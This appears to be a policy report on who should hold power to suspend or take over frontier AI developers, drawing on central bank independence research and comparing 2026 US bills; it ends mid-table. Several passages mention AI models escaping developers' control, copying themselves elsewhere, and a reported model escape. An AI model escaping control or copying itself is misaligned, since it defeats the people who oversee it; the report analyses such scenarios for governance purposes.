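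An amendment that weakens an authority can also look harmless. In 2018 New Zealand added employment to its central bank's goals and moved decisions from the governor to a committee on which the Treasury has a representative. People can defend both changes on their merits. But SUERF's *Populism and central bank independence* warns that a governor can stay in office while the bank's legal mandate and freedom to act shrink. A small amendment to an AI statute could likewise raise the threshold for what counts as an escape, and hardly anyone outside the industry would notice.

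Cutting the authority's budget is easier still, because it takes only one line in an annual spending bill. Months later, posts are unfilled and evaluations are late. Fees paid by developers would help make the authority less dependent on that bill, although its head can decline to collect them.

Politicians can also wait for a vacancy and appoint someone who agrees with them. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) found that governments' choices of central bank governor had become more political since the 1980s, particularly after reforms meant to insulate the banks. It based this on biographies, press reports and expert opinions. This is another case of the seesaw effect, since a government that can no longer give a central bank orders has more reason to choose a governor who will do what it wants without them.

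Bolhuis, Mano and Thorell (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Undermining Central Bank Independence*, studied 132 changes of central bank governor in 28 economies between 2000 and 2024, using news coverage to judge whether each was politically motivated. After a political change, short-term interest rates fell, inflation rose, and economic growth picked up for a while. Long-term inflation expectations rose only if the new governor had unorthodox views, by between half a percentage point and one point within two years. Choosing a respected professional seems to limit the damage even when the motive is political. Bolhuis and colleagues admit that deciding which changes were political involves judgement. Most of the advanced economies in their data had no political changes, so the results apply more to emerging markets than to the United States.

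The last way to overrule the authority is to bypass it using other government powers. If the authority cleared a model, the Commerce Department could still demand an export licence for it, as it did for Anthropic's models in June. The authority's decision would formally stand, but the model would be offline. A president might also try to use the Defense Production Act to make a developer keep supplying a model that the authority had suspended. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with that act in February over a different dispute. Congress can try to prevent such moves by making the authority's procedure the only lawful way to suspend a model, and the pending FRONTIER Act has an exclusivity clause. But Congress could hardly take away every export, procurement and emergency power that applies to AI companies, because the government needs those powers for other purposes.

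### Pressure that leaves no order behind

Elected officials can often change an authority's decision just by asking. Binder measured how often politicians put pressure on central banks by recording each mention of it in the country reports that two business information firms publish regularly. Her data cover 118 central banks in every quarter since 2010. By late 2019, about 39 percent of them had come under pressure at least once, nearly always to make borrowing cheaper. In an average quarter, 6 percent were under pressure, and in early 2019 the share reached 14 percent.

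Legal independence made almost no difference to how often central banks faced political pressure. Turkey's central bank had stronger legal protection than about nine in ten others, yet it faced pressure in 60 percent of quarters. In 2021 and 2022, President Erdoğan pushed it to cut interest rates while prices were rising fast, and inflation peaked at more than 85 percent (Kedia 2026, *Fixing Central Bank Politicisation*). Pressure was less frequent in countries with strong checks and balances, which supports Keefer and Stasavage's argument.

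Binder also found that inflation tended to rise after pressure even when the bank reportedly resisted. She suggests that people start to doubt the bank because it might give in next time. But politicians may complain most when the economy is already in trouble, and her method cannot fully separate the two explanations. It also misses any pressure too discreet for the reports to mention, so the true figures are probably higher.

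The United States has a much longer record. Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, searched the daily schedules of presidents from Franklin Roosevelt to Barack Obama and found more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had 6. Contacts alone don't show pressure, because a president may just want advice during a recession. Drechsel therefore built his analysis around the second half of 1971, when Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the next year's election and spoke to the Federal Reserve's chairman, Arthur Burns, 34 times. He used a statistical model to look for similar episodes, in which contacts increased, interest rates fell and prices rose.

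Drechsel estimates that half as much pressure as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7 percent over the following decade. He found little sign of any gain in output and no change in unemployment. The method assumes that prices rise at first, so the findings are the size and persistence of the increase and the lack of a boom. The result also holds when he includes Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Federal Reserve in the 1960s, so it does not rest on Nixon alone. Bolhuis and colleagues, however, found a short burst of growth, so it is unclear whether politicians get even a temporary benefit.

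Pressure also raised expected inflation more than an ordinary cut in interest rates did. Drechsel attributes this to publicity, because people who see a president pressuring the central bank expect more pressure to follow. When he added a measure of newspaper coverage to the model, the effect on prices became stronger.

A developer that reads about the president's calls to an AI authority may stop paying for precautions, even if the authority would not have given in. Publicity alone therefore does not solve the problem. Unless it also has consequences for the president, it just gives developers a reason to relax.

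The Federal Reserve's recent experience suggests that publicity can do this. In January 2026 its chairman, Jerome Powell, learned that he was under criminal investigation over his testimony to Congress about the cost of renovating the bank's headquarters. After ignoring Trump's insults for months, he released a video calling the investigation a pretext for interfering with interest rates. Some Republican senators took his side. Kohn thinks that Powell was right to speak out and that it rallied support, but he finds the overall response in Congress troubling because many Republicans were reluctant to confront the president directly. The head of a new AI authority would be unknown to most voters and would lack the backing of an institution as well known as the Federal Reserve.

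### Which overrides can carry a price?

Lohmann argues that an institution is only as strong as the audience that would punish a politician for breaking it. Voters can impose the greatest penalty, but they notice only simple events such as a dismissal and cannot easily tell a justified override from a cynical one. Experts can tell the difference, but there are too few to swing an election. The German central bank did well, in her view, because it had several audiences. The public cared about inflation, bank watchers forgave it for missing its targets when it had a good reason, and the state governments guarded their right to appoint most members of its council.

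An AI authority could try to assemble something similar, and each form of override needs a different audience.

| Form of override | Who notices without any new rule | What could raise the price |
|---|---|---|
| Open order | The press and the public | A signature, published reasons and an expiry date |
| Repeal or amendment | Congress and lobbyists | A published opinion from the authority on every amendment |
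| Budget cut | The authority's staff | Fees, and a yearly list of work left undone |
| Appointing an ally | Senators at the confirmation hearing | Technical qualifications written into the statute |
| Use of other powers | The developer | A duty to state whether the authority agrees |
| Private pressure | Hardly anyone | A public log of contacts, and publication of staff findings |

Private pressure is the hardest to expose. Drechsel could count Nixon's calls only because the government keeps the president's schedule and eventually releases it. An AI authority could publish its contacts with the White House, the cabinet and developers within a week. Officials would find ways around the log, for instance by asking a mutual friend to pass on a message. Publishing the staff's recommendation next to the final decision would be harder to evade, because any difference would need an explanation.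 But this would not help if the staff already shaped their recommendations to suit the authority's head.

The open order is the easiest to make politically painful, but if an order brings a president a week of bad headlines and a private telephone call has no consequences for him, he will make the call. In the United States, the call carries a threat because the president can now dismiss the heads of almost any agency. An override clause should therefore not be too painful to use. Rasminsky's arrangement is a reasonable model because it gave the minister a lawful and fairly simple way to prevail, but required him to say publicly that he was using it.

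### Letting a model resume, or ordering it to stop

Elected officials could overrule an AI authority by letting a suspended model run again or by halting a model the authority had cleared. Central bank laws treat orders to raise interest rates and orders to lower them alike, but an AI statute should probably treat the two kinds of override differently.

If an official mistakenly halts a safe model for three days, its users are annoyed and its developer loses three days' income. But if the official lets a dangerous one run for three days, the model may copy itself elsewhere or help somebody carry out an attack, and a new suspension would come too late.

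The two kinds of override also differ in who is likely to challenge them. A developer whose model the government halts has lawyers, money and a strong reason to sue. When an official lets a model resume, the developer has no reason to sue, and hardly anyone else is in a position to. The statute therefore has to provide for scrutiny without relying on a lawsuit. It could require the official to sign and publish the order to resume, with the authority's findings attached, and have the order expire unless Congress extends it. If the reasons are secret, the public could still see who signed the order and when it expires.

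When an elected official orders a halt, a short deadline and review by a judge matter more than bad publicity. In the earlier illustration, the opportunist would gain 4 by suspending a careful developer's model that the authority had left alone, but would lose 8 by overriding the authority, which is enough to stop him. If his political gain from hurting the company were more than 22 instead of 18, he would go ahead, and a president feuding with a company might well value a halt that highly. Bad publicity would not deter him if his supporters enjoyed the fight, but a judge who asked for evidence might.

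There is still reason to let elected officials order a halt quickly, because the authority could be too friendly with the industry or too slow, and the president may learn something from the intelligence agencies that the authority's staff do not know. Congress could let the president order a halt for 72 hours without a judge's approval, the same length of time as Rasser's proposed emergency review. Under that rule, the government would have had to show a judge its evidence within three days of its June letter to Anthropic.

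Even a 72-hour halt could ruin a product launch or a sale of shares, and a president could threaten a new one every week to extract a favour. The statute would have to forbid another halt based on the same evidence. He could still make the threat in private, and the developer might prefer to give in.

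## What is lost in accountability

Voters can punish a president or his party at the next election if he overrules an AI authority and a disaster follows, but they have nobody to vote out if the authority's own decision causes the disaster. The democratic objection to delegation rests mainly on this difference. Stepping in at a frontier developer moves wealth and power from some people to others, affects national security and is hard to undo. Only people whom voters can remove should make choices like that.

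The strength of the objection depends on the authority's powers. Suspending one model for 45 days is a much smaller step than appointing outside managers to run the company or transferring it to a new owner.

### Winners, losers and what can be undone

If a model earned its developer $60 billion a year (an invented figure), a 45-day suspension would cost about $7.4 billion in sales, and some customers would switch to a competitor permanently. But the shareholders would still own the company, and the model could return. Outside managers appointed by the state would hold political power, because they would decide who gets the newest models first and how the armed forces may use them. The "temporary" takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac shows how long such control can last. A transfer of ownership would be the hardest of the three to undo, because a later government could give back the shares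 but not the researchers who had left.

Doing nothing also has losers, because if a dangerous model is left running, people who have never used it face harm that no later government can reverse. A decision can also create winners and losers when that isn't its purpose, as when a central bank raises interest rates and borrowers lose while savers gain.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that an independent agency may affect who gets what but should not make the big choices about it. In a later essay for the Cato Institute, he adds that legislators should settle any major distributive effects when they delegate. Congress could do this for suspensions by deciding beforehand whether customers get compensation and who pays. It could hardly do so for ownership, since nobody knows in advance who would buy the company or at what price.

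The national security objection is harder to answer. Even a short suspension could matter if the armed forces rely on the model. Exempting military copies would take the hardest cases away from the authority, but proposing this means accepting part of the objection.

### Must somebody answer to voters?

Tucker argues in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that representative democracy lets people despise the government without giving up on the system, because they can vote the government out. They can't vote out unelected officials. If an AI authority suspended a model that hospitals needed and patients died, people would direct some of their anger at the system itself.

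Elections are a crude check on decisions about AI models, though. Voters choose a president for many reasons, and a president in his second term will not face them again. Company executives, rather than elected officials, make most of these decisions today. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the voluntary commitments of frontier developers have no democratic authorisation, and no institution can compel a developer to withdraw a model. The Commerce Department's letter in June has since shown that officials can do so in practice. Even an independent authority would be more answerable to the public than company executives are.

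Even if choices about wealth, power and security belong to elected officials, those officials can make them beforehand, in a statute. In Tucker's account, the agency answers to the legislature for how it uses its powers, and legislators answer to voters for creating and keeping the agency. On this view, Congress decides that an escaped model must go offline, and the authority only establishes whether a model has escaped.

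This reply works only if the statute settles the hard question and Congress can later change it. The second condition is a problem in the United States, where laws are difficult to repeal. A minority of senators could block repeal, which would protect the authority from a hostile president but also from a majority of voters who had come to regret it.

### Tucker's seven conditions

Tucker does not accept expertise as a reason for independence, since experts can publish their advice and leave the decision to a politician. A commitment problem is not enough either, because nearly every part of government has one. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his full conditions. After wide public debate, a legislature may delegate to an independent agency only if:

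1. it can specify the goal;
2. people's views on the matter are fairly settled, and the harm at stake is large;
3. elected officials would have trouble committing themselves to the policy;
4. the agency's tools should work, and outside experts exist who can judge it;
5. the agency will not make big choices about distribution or values, or materially shift political power;
6. the legislature can oversee both the agency and the arrangement as a whole;
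7. society can give officials enough esteem to make them care about doing the job they were given.

An AI authority would pass some of these tests more easily than others. Hardly anyone wants models to escape from their developers, just as hardly anyone wants another financial crisis. But Americans have no settled view on how much economic growth to give up for a lower risk of catastrophe, and an authority told to "balance safety and innovation" would have to decide that for them.

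Tucker also says that a committee whose members have equal votes should make the agency's decisions, and that no single politician should be able to fill it with allies. He regards the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau as a case of excessive delegation because one person made its policy and its goals were vague. He also says an independent agency should not impose ruinous fines. Losing $7.4 billion would not ruin the largest developers, but losing 45 days of sales might ruin a small one, so the same suspension could satisfy this rule for one company and violate it for another.

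### Who would do the job better?

Two economic models compare elected and unelected officials by how they would behave. In Alesina and Tabellini (2007), in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, the result of a policy is the sum of an official's ability, effort and luck, and outsiders see only the total. A politician wants a result good enough for re-election. A bureaucrat wants to look as able as possible to colleagues and future employers. Let V be the variance of ability among possible officials and N the variance of luck. With a simple cost of effort, a²/2, and equal rewards for both, their efforts are

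bureaucrat: V / (V + N)

politician: 0.4 / √(V + N)

If N is 1, raising V from 1 to 4 raises the bureaucrat's effort from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers the politician's from 0.28 to 0.18. The direction of these changes matters more here than the levels, which depend on how much each official values the reward. When people differ greatly in ability, a good result is better evidence of talent, so the bureaucrat tries harder to produce one. The politician tries less hard because re-election now depends more on talent, which effort cannot change. Some people are far better than others at judging whether a model can escape, so this result favours an authority.

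Redistribution is different, because a politician dividing a cake among three voters can win by giving half each to two of them and nothing to the third. The politician can also work less, because a smaller cake still satisfies two people. Voters who do not know which group they will be in prefer a bureaucrat who is told to divide the cake equally. If the bureaucrat divides it arbitrarily, cautious voters prefer the politician, who at least looks after two in three. Politicians always prefer to keep the task. Alesina and Tabellini cite a study of India by Stuti Khemani, which found that an independent commission with set criteria shared revenue among the states more equitably than a commission of politicians did.

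Their work on officials with several tasks adds that bureaucrats suit cases where commitment is a problem or powerful interests have large stakes, and both are true of AI. Politicians do better where a decision needs flexibility, affects many other policies or requires compensating the losers. A takeover of a frontier developer would involve all three.

Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, ask who would decide more honestly. By "judge" they mean any official whom voters cannot remove. An official makes two decisions in turn, knowing which option is right. The public knows only that the popular option is right with probability p. The official shares the public's interests with probability g, and otherwise wants the wrong option. The expected number of right decisions is

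judge: 2g

politician who mainly wants to stay in office: p + g

politician who mainly cares about the decision: g × [1 + g + 2p(1 − g)]

With p = 0.6 and g = 0.8, the judge gets 1.6 decisions right. The politician who wants to stay in office gets only 1.4, because he chooses the popular option the first time whatever he knows. The politician who cares about the decision gets 1.63, because he decides as honestly as the judge and voters can replace him before the second decision if the first looks suspicious.

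Maskin and Tirole conclude that unelected officials are suited to technical decisions, especially if the public knows little and results appear slowly, but that these officials should have less discretion than politicians. They would leave the most important decisions, such as whether to go to war, to politicians, because a politician facing such a decision is likely to care more about her legacy than about keeping her job.

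This last conclusion is less convincing for a takeover of an AI company. The politician's small advantage, 0.03 in the example, comes entirely from the voters' chance to choose somebody better before the next decision. If the first decision is irreversible and no comparable decision follows, that chance is worth little. Maskin and Tirole also favour unelected officials where the majority may seriously harm a minority, and the owners of an unpopular company are a minority.

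### The three measures

None of these authors wrote about AI, so the verdicts in the table come from applying their tests.

| Measure | Tucker | Alesina and Tabellini | Maskin and Tirole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending a model for 45 days | The authority, if outsiders can check the trigger | The authority | The authority, with little discretion |
| Appointing outside managers | Politicians, except for a narrow rescue | Divided | Politicians, with a court protecting the owners |
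| Transferring ownership | Politicians | Politicians, unless the law can fix fair terms beforehand | Politicians, with a court protecting the owners |

All three tests would let an authority suspend a model, but they differ on what follows if nobody can measure the danger well. Tucker would rule out independence in that case, because the public could not tell whether the agency was doing its job. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, poor measurement makes both politicians and bureaucrats work less, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Tucker has the better argument, since a politician who performs badly can still lose an election over something else. The narrow goal discussed earlier, that a developer must be able to find and switch off every copy of its models, would come much closer to meeting Tucker's test than a goal of preventing catastrophe would.

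Outside managers are the hardest case. Tucker does not object to every takeover by an independent agency. He counts the FDIC as an independent agency, and he wants a legal procedure for winding up bankrupt financial firms. The owners of a bankrupt bank have usually lost their investment already, and the law ranks its creditors, so a receiver has few choices left about who gains and who loses. But a dangerous AI developer may be immensely profitable, and managers who ran it for a year would have to decide which customers, countries and military projects came first. Tucker's conditions could perhaps allow managers who had a single task, such as regaining control of an escaped model, and had to leave once they had done it.

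Repeated suspensions could blur the distinction between temporary and permanent intervention. Eight suspensions of 45 days last almost a year, by which time the developer's customers and many of its staff may have left. The authority might therefore be allowed to renew an order once on its own, but need outside approval for any further renewal.

### Experts who come from the industry

In regulatory capture, an agency gradually comes to serve the companies it regulates. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) says that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know much more than their regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. AI has all three features. Capture can happen without bribery. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that it often develops through ordinary contact, and that regulators find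 it hard not to defer to companies that understand the technology better.

An AI authority would hire from the developers, and many of its staff would expect to return to them. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose fixed terms, declared interests, technical advice from outside the developers, and a waiting period before staff may join a company they supervised. They admit that these rules only reduce the authority's dependence on developers and make it more visible. A waiting period also makes it harder to recruit staff, who would already earn much less than in the industry.

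Separating testing from enforcement might help. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) says that institutes without regulatory powers are better placed to work with companies, although combining the two jobs could produce technically sounder rules. With separate bodies, the testers could work closely with developers while the enforcement body had little contact with them. But the enforcement body would then depend on the testers for nearly all its information.

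Groups other than the companies could also capture the authority. Curi reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that critics have attacked some outside evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much research on the dangers of AI. An authority staffed from that movement might be too ready to suspend models. Ball also expects pressure from lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, who all have reasons to slow down products that compete with them, and a single AI regulator would give them one place to lobby.

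Politicians are exposed to all these groups too, and they also need campaign money. The risk of capture is therefore a poor reason to prefer politicians to an authority, but a better reason to worry about concentrating the power in one place, whoever holds it.

### Several overseers instead of one

Ball's alternative is competing private bodies, licensed and overseen by the government. A developer could choose to be certified by one of them in return for protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Ball argues that these bodies would adopt new technology faster than a government agency and would not depend on Congress for money. Developers might also trust them with commercial secrets. He asks why people who dislike monopolies elsewhere assume that regulation should be one.

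Banking offers some support. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of New York's clearing house in the years before the Federal Reserve existed. If there were rumours about a member bank, the clearing house inspected it, and it suspended or expelled any bank that did not pass.

A weakness of Ball's scheme is that a developer could choose the most lenient certifier, although Ball proposes safeguards against this. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions before both collapsed. They propose that developers pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no company pays its own examiners. Ball's scheme is also voluntary. If a private body withdrew a certificate, the developer would be exposed to lawsuits, but the model would keep running.

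Private bodies are even less accountable to voters than a public authority, but they could do the testing. If three licensed testers examined the same model and published separate findings, a developer, a president or the authority would find it harder to suppress an unwelcome one. A public body would then decide whether to issue an order. This arrangement would give up much of Ball's competition between regulators, but a captured authority could no longer rely on a single source of evidence.

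### Delegating to avoid blame

In the 1980s the political scientist Morris Fiorina argued that legislators hand decisions to agencies partly to shift responsibility. They take credit for dealing with a problem, while the agency takes the blame for the burdens the solution imposes. Tucker thinks Congress still has strong reasons to do this. Congress has told federal agencies to serve "the public convenience, interest, or necessity" and to keep energy charges "just and reasonable", which leaves nearly every hard choice to the agencies.

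Under an AI statute against "unacceptable risk", developers could not predict what the authority would do, and voters could not tell whether to blame Congress or the authority. Tucker writes in his Cato essay that committing to something vague is hardly commitment at all. So a Congress that passed such a statute to avoid blame would sacrifice accountability without gaining much credibility.

Elected officials can still avoid blame when they keep the power to step in. In July the Trump administration was reportedly choosing who could use the newest models while a White House official denied that the government approved releases. An authority that signed its own orders would have been easier to hold to account. The desire to avoid blame can also make officials less willing to hold off from intervening, as in the earlier illustration. The wording of the statute matters more than the motives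 of the legislators who wrote it. If Congress itself writes into law that a model must go offline after an escape, voters can understand what its members voted for and hold it against them.

### A power of its own

Tucker worries that an independent agency can become an "overmighty citizen", beyond the ordinary checks on government. The worry is greater for a body that can take over AI developers. A bank's receiver acquires loans and deposits, but a frontier developer's receiver would acquire systems that can write software, find weaknesses in computer networks and persuade people. It could use those systems to resist the politicians who were supposed to oversee it.

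An authority that could only stop models would be far less dangerous. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the tribunes of ancient Rome, who could forbid an action but not take charge of it. The statute could similarly bar the authority from using the models it suspends, except to test them. If outside managers were necessary, another body could hold the weights, and the two would have to agree before anybody ran the model for a new purpose. Even then, an authority with a few hundred employees would need courts and cloud companies to carry out its orders, so it would have less power in practice than in law.

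The same fear counts against giving the power to a president. Tucker defends independent central banks partly on constitutional grounds. A government that can create money can pay its bills without asking the legislature for taxes, so he thinks elected ministers are the last people who should control money creation. A president who controlled the leading AI systems might similarly no longer need the cooperation of many officials, analysts and soldiers. This is an argument for denying the president takeover powers even if he would keep every promise he made. It fits better with dividing those powers among several bodies, and it does not show that one independent agency should have them.

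### What the remedies cost

The usual remedies make an authority more answerable by letting outsiders back into its decisions, which costs some of its insulation.

Publishing reasons is the accountability measure with the smallest drawbacks. An authority that must explain each order will find it harder to treat two similar developers differently. But lobbyists can use its reasons to work out where to apply pressure, and hostile politicians can quote them.

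Tucker would have judges review an agency's decisions more closely when its goal is vaguer or basic rights are at stake. If the goal is clear and no basic rights are at stake, a court need only ask whether the decision was unreasonable. If rights are at stake, it should ask whether a milder measure would have been enough. If the goal is also vague, the court should examine the merits of the decision itself. A short suspension under a precise trigger would get the lightest review, and a takeover under a vague mandate would get the heaviest. American courts already use "hard look" review, in which judges ask whether an agency considered the evidence and explained its choice. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) counts this kind of review among the lessons of administrative law.

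The more closely judges review a decision, the more they end up making it themselves. They are also slow, and a court that needed two months would rule on a 45-day suspension after it had ended. Tucker doubts that judges can solve the main problem, because voters can't remove most judges either.

Hearings let elected officials oversee the authority directly. A committee can ask why the authority suspended one model and spared another, and whether Congress should change the trigger. It can also pressure the authority to spare a donor, as five senators pressured the regulator of Lincoln Savings and Loan. Congress could reduce this danger by holding hearings on a fixed timetable and staying out of pending cases, although nobody could force an individual senator to follow those rules.

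Time limits protect a developer from an order that officials have forgotten or no longer think is justified. But a short suspension may not deter a developer. In the earlier illustration, precautions cost the developer 8 and suspension costs it 30. If a strict time limit cut the cost of suspension to 6, the developer would skip the precautions even if it were certain to be caught. The order should therefore be renewable until the developer has fixed the problem. Each renewal gives the developer another chance to lobby and another chance to show that the model is safe.

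A sunset clause ends the authority's powers after, say, seven years unless Congress renews them. It answers the complaint that voters might be stuck with an authority they no longer want. But the Senate rules that let a minority block a repeal also let a minority block the renewal, so developers need only persuade Congress to do nothing. As the date approaches, a developer may also decide that precautions are not worth taking for an authority that is about to expire. It would make sense to put a sunset on the power to appoint managers, which is the hardest to justify democratically, and let the power to suspend continue until Congress repeals it.

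### When the evidence is secret

All of these remedies work less well if the authority cannot say what it found. A detailed explanation of how a model helps somebody make a weapon could itself help somebody make one, so the authority might publish only a sentence of reasons. A judge might read the evidence without the developer's lawyers present, and a congressional committee might hear it in closed session. Most members of Congress would then vote on renewing the authority's powers without knowing how it had used them.

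Bank supervisors insist that they cannot publish what they know about a bank's condition, so legislators can judge their work only after a bank has failed. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and thinks it is incompatible with democratic values. An AI authority with classified findings would ask for the same trust but lack the FDIC's long record.

Some information needs to be secret only for a time. Tucker accepts delayed publication when publishing early would do harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let officials classify the content of a decision record but never its existence, and would require them to state why and for how long they are withholding anything. If the authority suspended a model, the public would then know that day that it had done so, who had voted for it and when the evidence was due to be released. In court, a lawyer with a security clearance could argue the developer's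 side. The US court that approves intelligence surveillance has been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue for privacy and civil liberties since 2015.

CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has nearly the opposite arrangement. The public no longer sees its research, according to ABC News, and its staff report informally to the White House, which is the office an independent authority would need protection from.

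## Who would decide under the bills and proposals of 2026

Congress could replace this arrangement. By early December 2026, its members had put forward four main bills that would let the government stop a dangerous model. Three would give that power to the Commerce Department and one to the Department of Homeland Security; none relies on an independent authority.

### The FRONTIER Act as introduced

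Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that they took the bill's core from a 269-page discussion draft that was then seven weeks old. Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

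Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by helping somebody with a weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. This definition is much more precise than "unacceptable risk", although somebody still has to estimate the danger. Lawful activity by the federal government does not count, so the Secretary could not stop a model because of what the armed forces were lawfully doing with it.

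An order can cover training, internal use and public release, and it normally extends to modified copies of the model. The procedure has four steps.

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer must first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close, in which case the Secretary must explain this in writing.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. The Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request and has to show that adequate evidence supports the order, but he also chooses the hearing officer.
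3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or 7 days after the ruling if that is sooner. To keep the model offline, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding. This lasts 90 days, and he can renew it any number of times if he makes a new finding each time.
4. Once there is a final order, the developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington. The judge may set it aside only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

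A developer that asked for a hearing on the first day could therefore wait 37 days before a judge looked at the evidence, and one that took the full 10 days to ask could wait 45. The bill exempts claims that section 8 or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A developer that accused the Secretary of punishing it for criticism, as Anthropic successfully did in August, might fall outside that exemption and have to wait.

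The bill also creates an Under Secretary for AI Security, who writes the detailed rules. The Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and must consult them before making a finding, but does not need their agreement.

The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must each hire a licensed private verifier to assess their precautions. If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary then considers whether to issue an order, but section 8 does not require him to issue one or to explain why he has not. He must publish final orders, renewals and rescissions, but not refusals to act.

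A refusal might still become known, because attorneys general of states that opt in receive the verifiers' supplemental reports, which must assess whether a newly discovered problem threatens an imminent catastrophe. The attorneys general could publicly question the refusal, but they could not issue the order themselves.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes section 8 as the only way any federal actor may restrict a model on these grounds. The clause names the President among those actors, and a developer could challenge in court any order that bypassed it.

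### The events of 2026 under the July bill

The exclusivity clause applies only to measures that rest wholly or substantially on an imminent catastrophic risk. It would not have stopped Pete Hegseth's measures against Anthropic in March, because he never argued that Claude was about to cause a catastrophe.

The June letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a less clear case. If the Commerce Department had justified the letter by citing an imminent catastrophe, Anthropic could have asked a judge to declare it unenforceable. Officials could have tried to avoid that challenge by citing the ordinary aims of export control instead. Had they used section 8, they would have had to describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the order and send Congress a copy within three days. Anthropic would then have known much more about why it had to withdraw its models. But the shutdown lasted 18 days,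 so it could have ended while the order was still provisional and no judge could review it.

Under the bill, the escape of OpenAI's model in July would have counted as a loss of control, a "critical safety incident" that the company would have had to report. The Secretary could have issued an order only if the danger was greater, on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and even then could have chosen not to.

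The July bill would therefore do much more to prevent opportunistic seizure than to prevent forbearance, so a developer that expects to be indispensable would have little reason to fear it.

The financial penalties are also modest for the largest companies, at up to $10 million a day for each violation of an order. A model that earned $60 billion a year, the invented figure used earlier, would bring in about $164 million a day, so a developer could profit by ignoring the order and paying the penalty. The stronger deterrents are a court injunction and up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully breaks the order.

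### The other bills

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be technically able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. This power would cover systems that officials consider capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

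A requirement to keep a working switch is close to the narrow goal discussed earlier. Throttling might make officials less reluctant to act, since slowing a model down harms its users less than removing it. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in October, in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, had backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

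If Congress passed both July bills unchanged, the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause could prevent Homeland Security from ordering a shutdown when a catastrophe is imminent. The developer could then argue for keeping the model running while two departments disputed which was in charge.

More proposals appeared in the first week of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

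Trahan's revision sets no binding federal safety standards and, like the July version, relies on private verifiers. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. The July version would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, but the revision leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the other two bills. Keeping those laws reduces forbearance, because a president who protected a developer could not alone stop California from enforcing its own law. It also lets state politicians, as well as federal ones, act against an unpopular company.

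Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. Licensing makes forbearance harder before release, because a new model stays off the market if an official does nothing. But it makes opportunistic seizure easier, because an official can hold back a disliked company's model by not acting on its application. The scheme would need a deadline for decisions, a duty to give reasons for refusal, and a separate power to stop a model that became dangerous after approval.

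The SAFE AI Act comes from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. In November, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, but did not name who would hold it. Hashim and colleagues report that the later draft would give it to the Commerce Secretary. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before either public release or internal use. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gained capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of their development.

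The Secretary would almost immediately get the power to halt models, but most of the act's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, he could halt a model without most of the standards and inspections meant to guide him. Officials in June 2026 were in much the same position, although a statute would at least settle whether officials had the power to halt models.

In the table comparing the bills, "General law" means that, unless the final text says otherwise, other federal agencies keep their existing powers and a developer can challenge a final order in federal court.

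| Bill | Who decides | Appointment and dismissal | Duty or choice | Can others act around it? | Who reviews it? |
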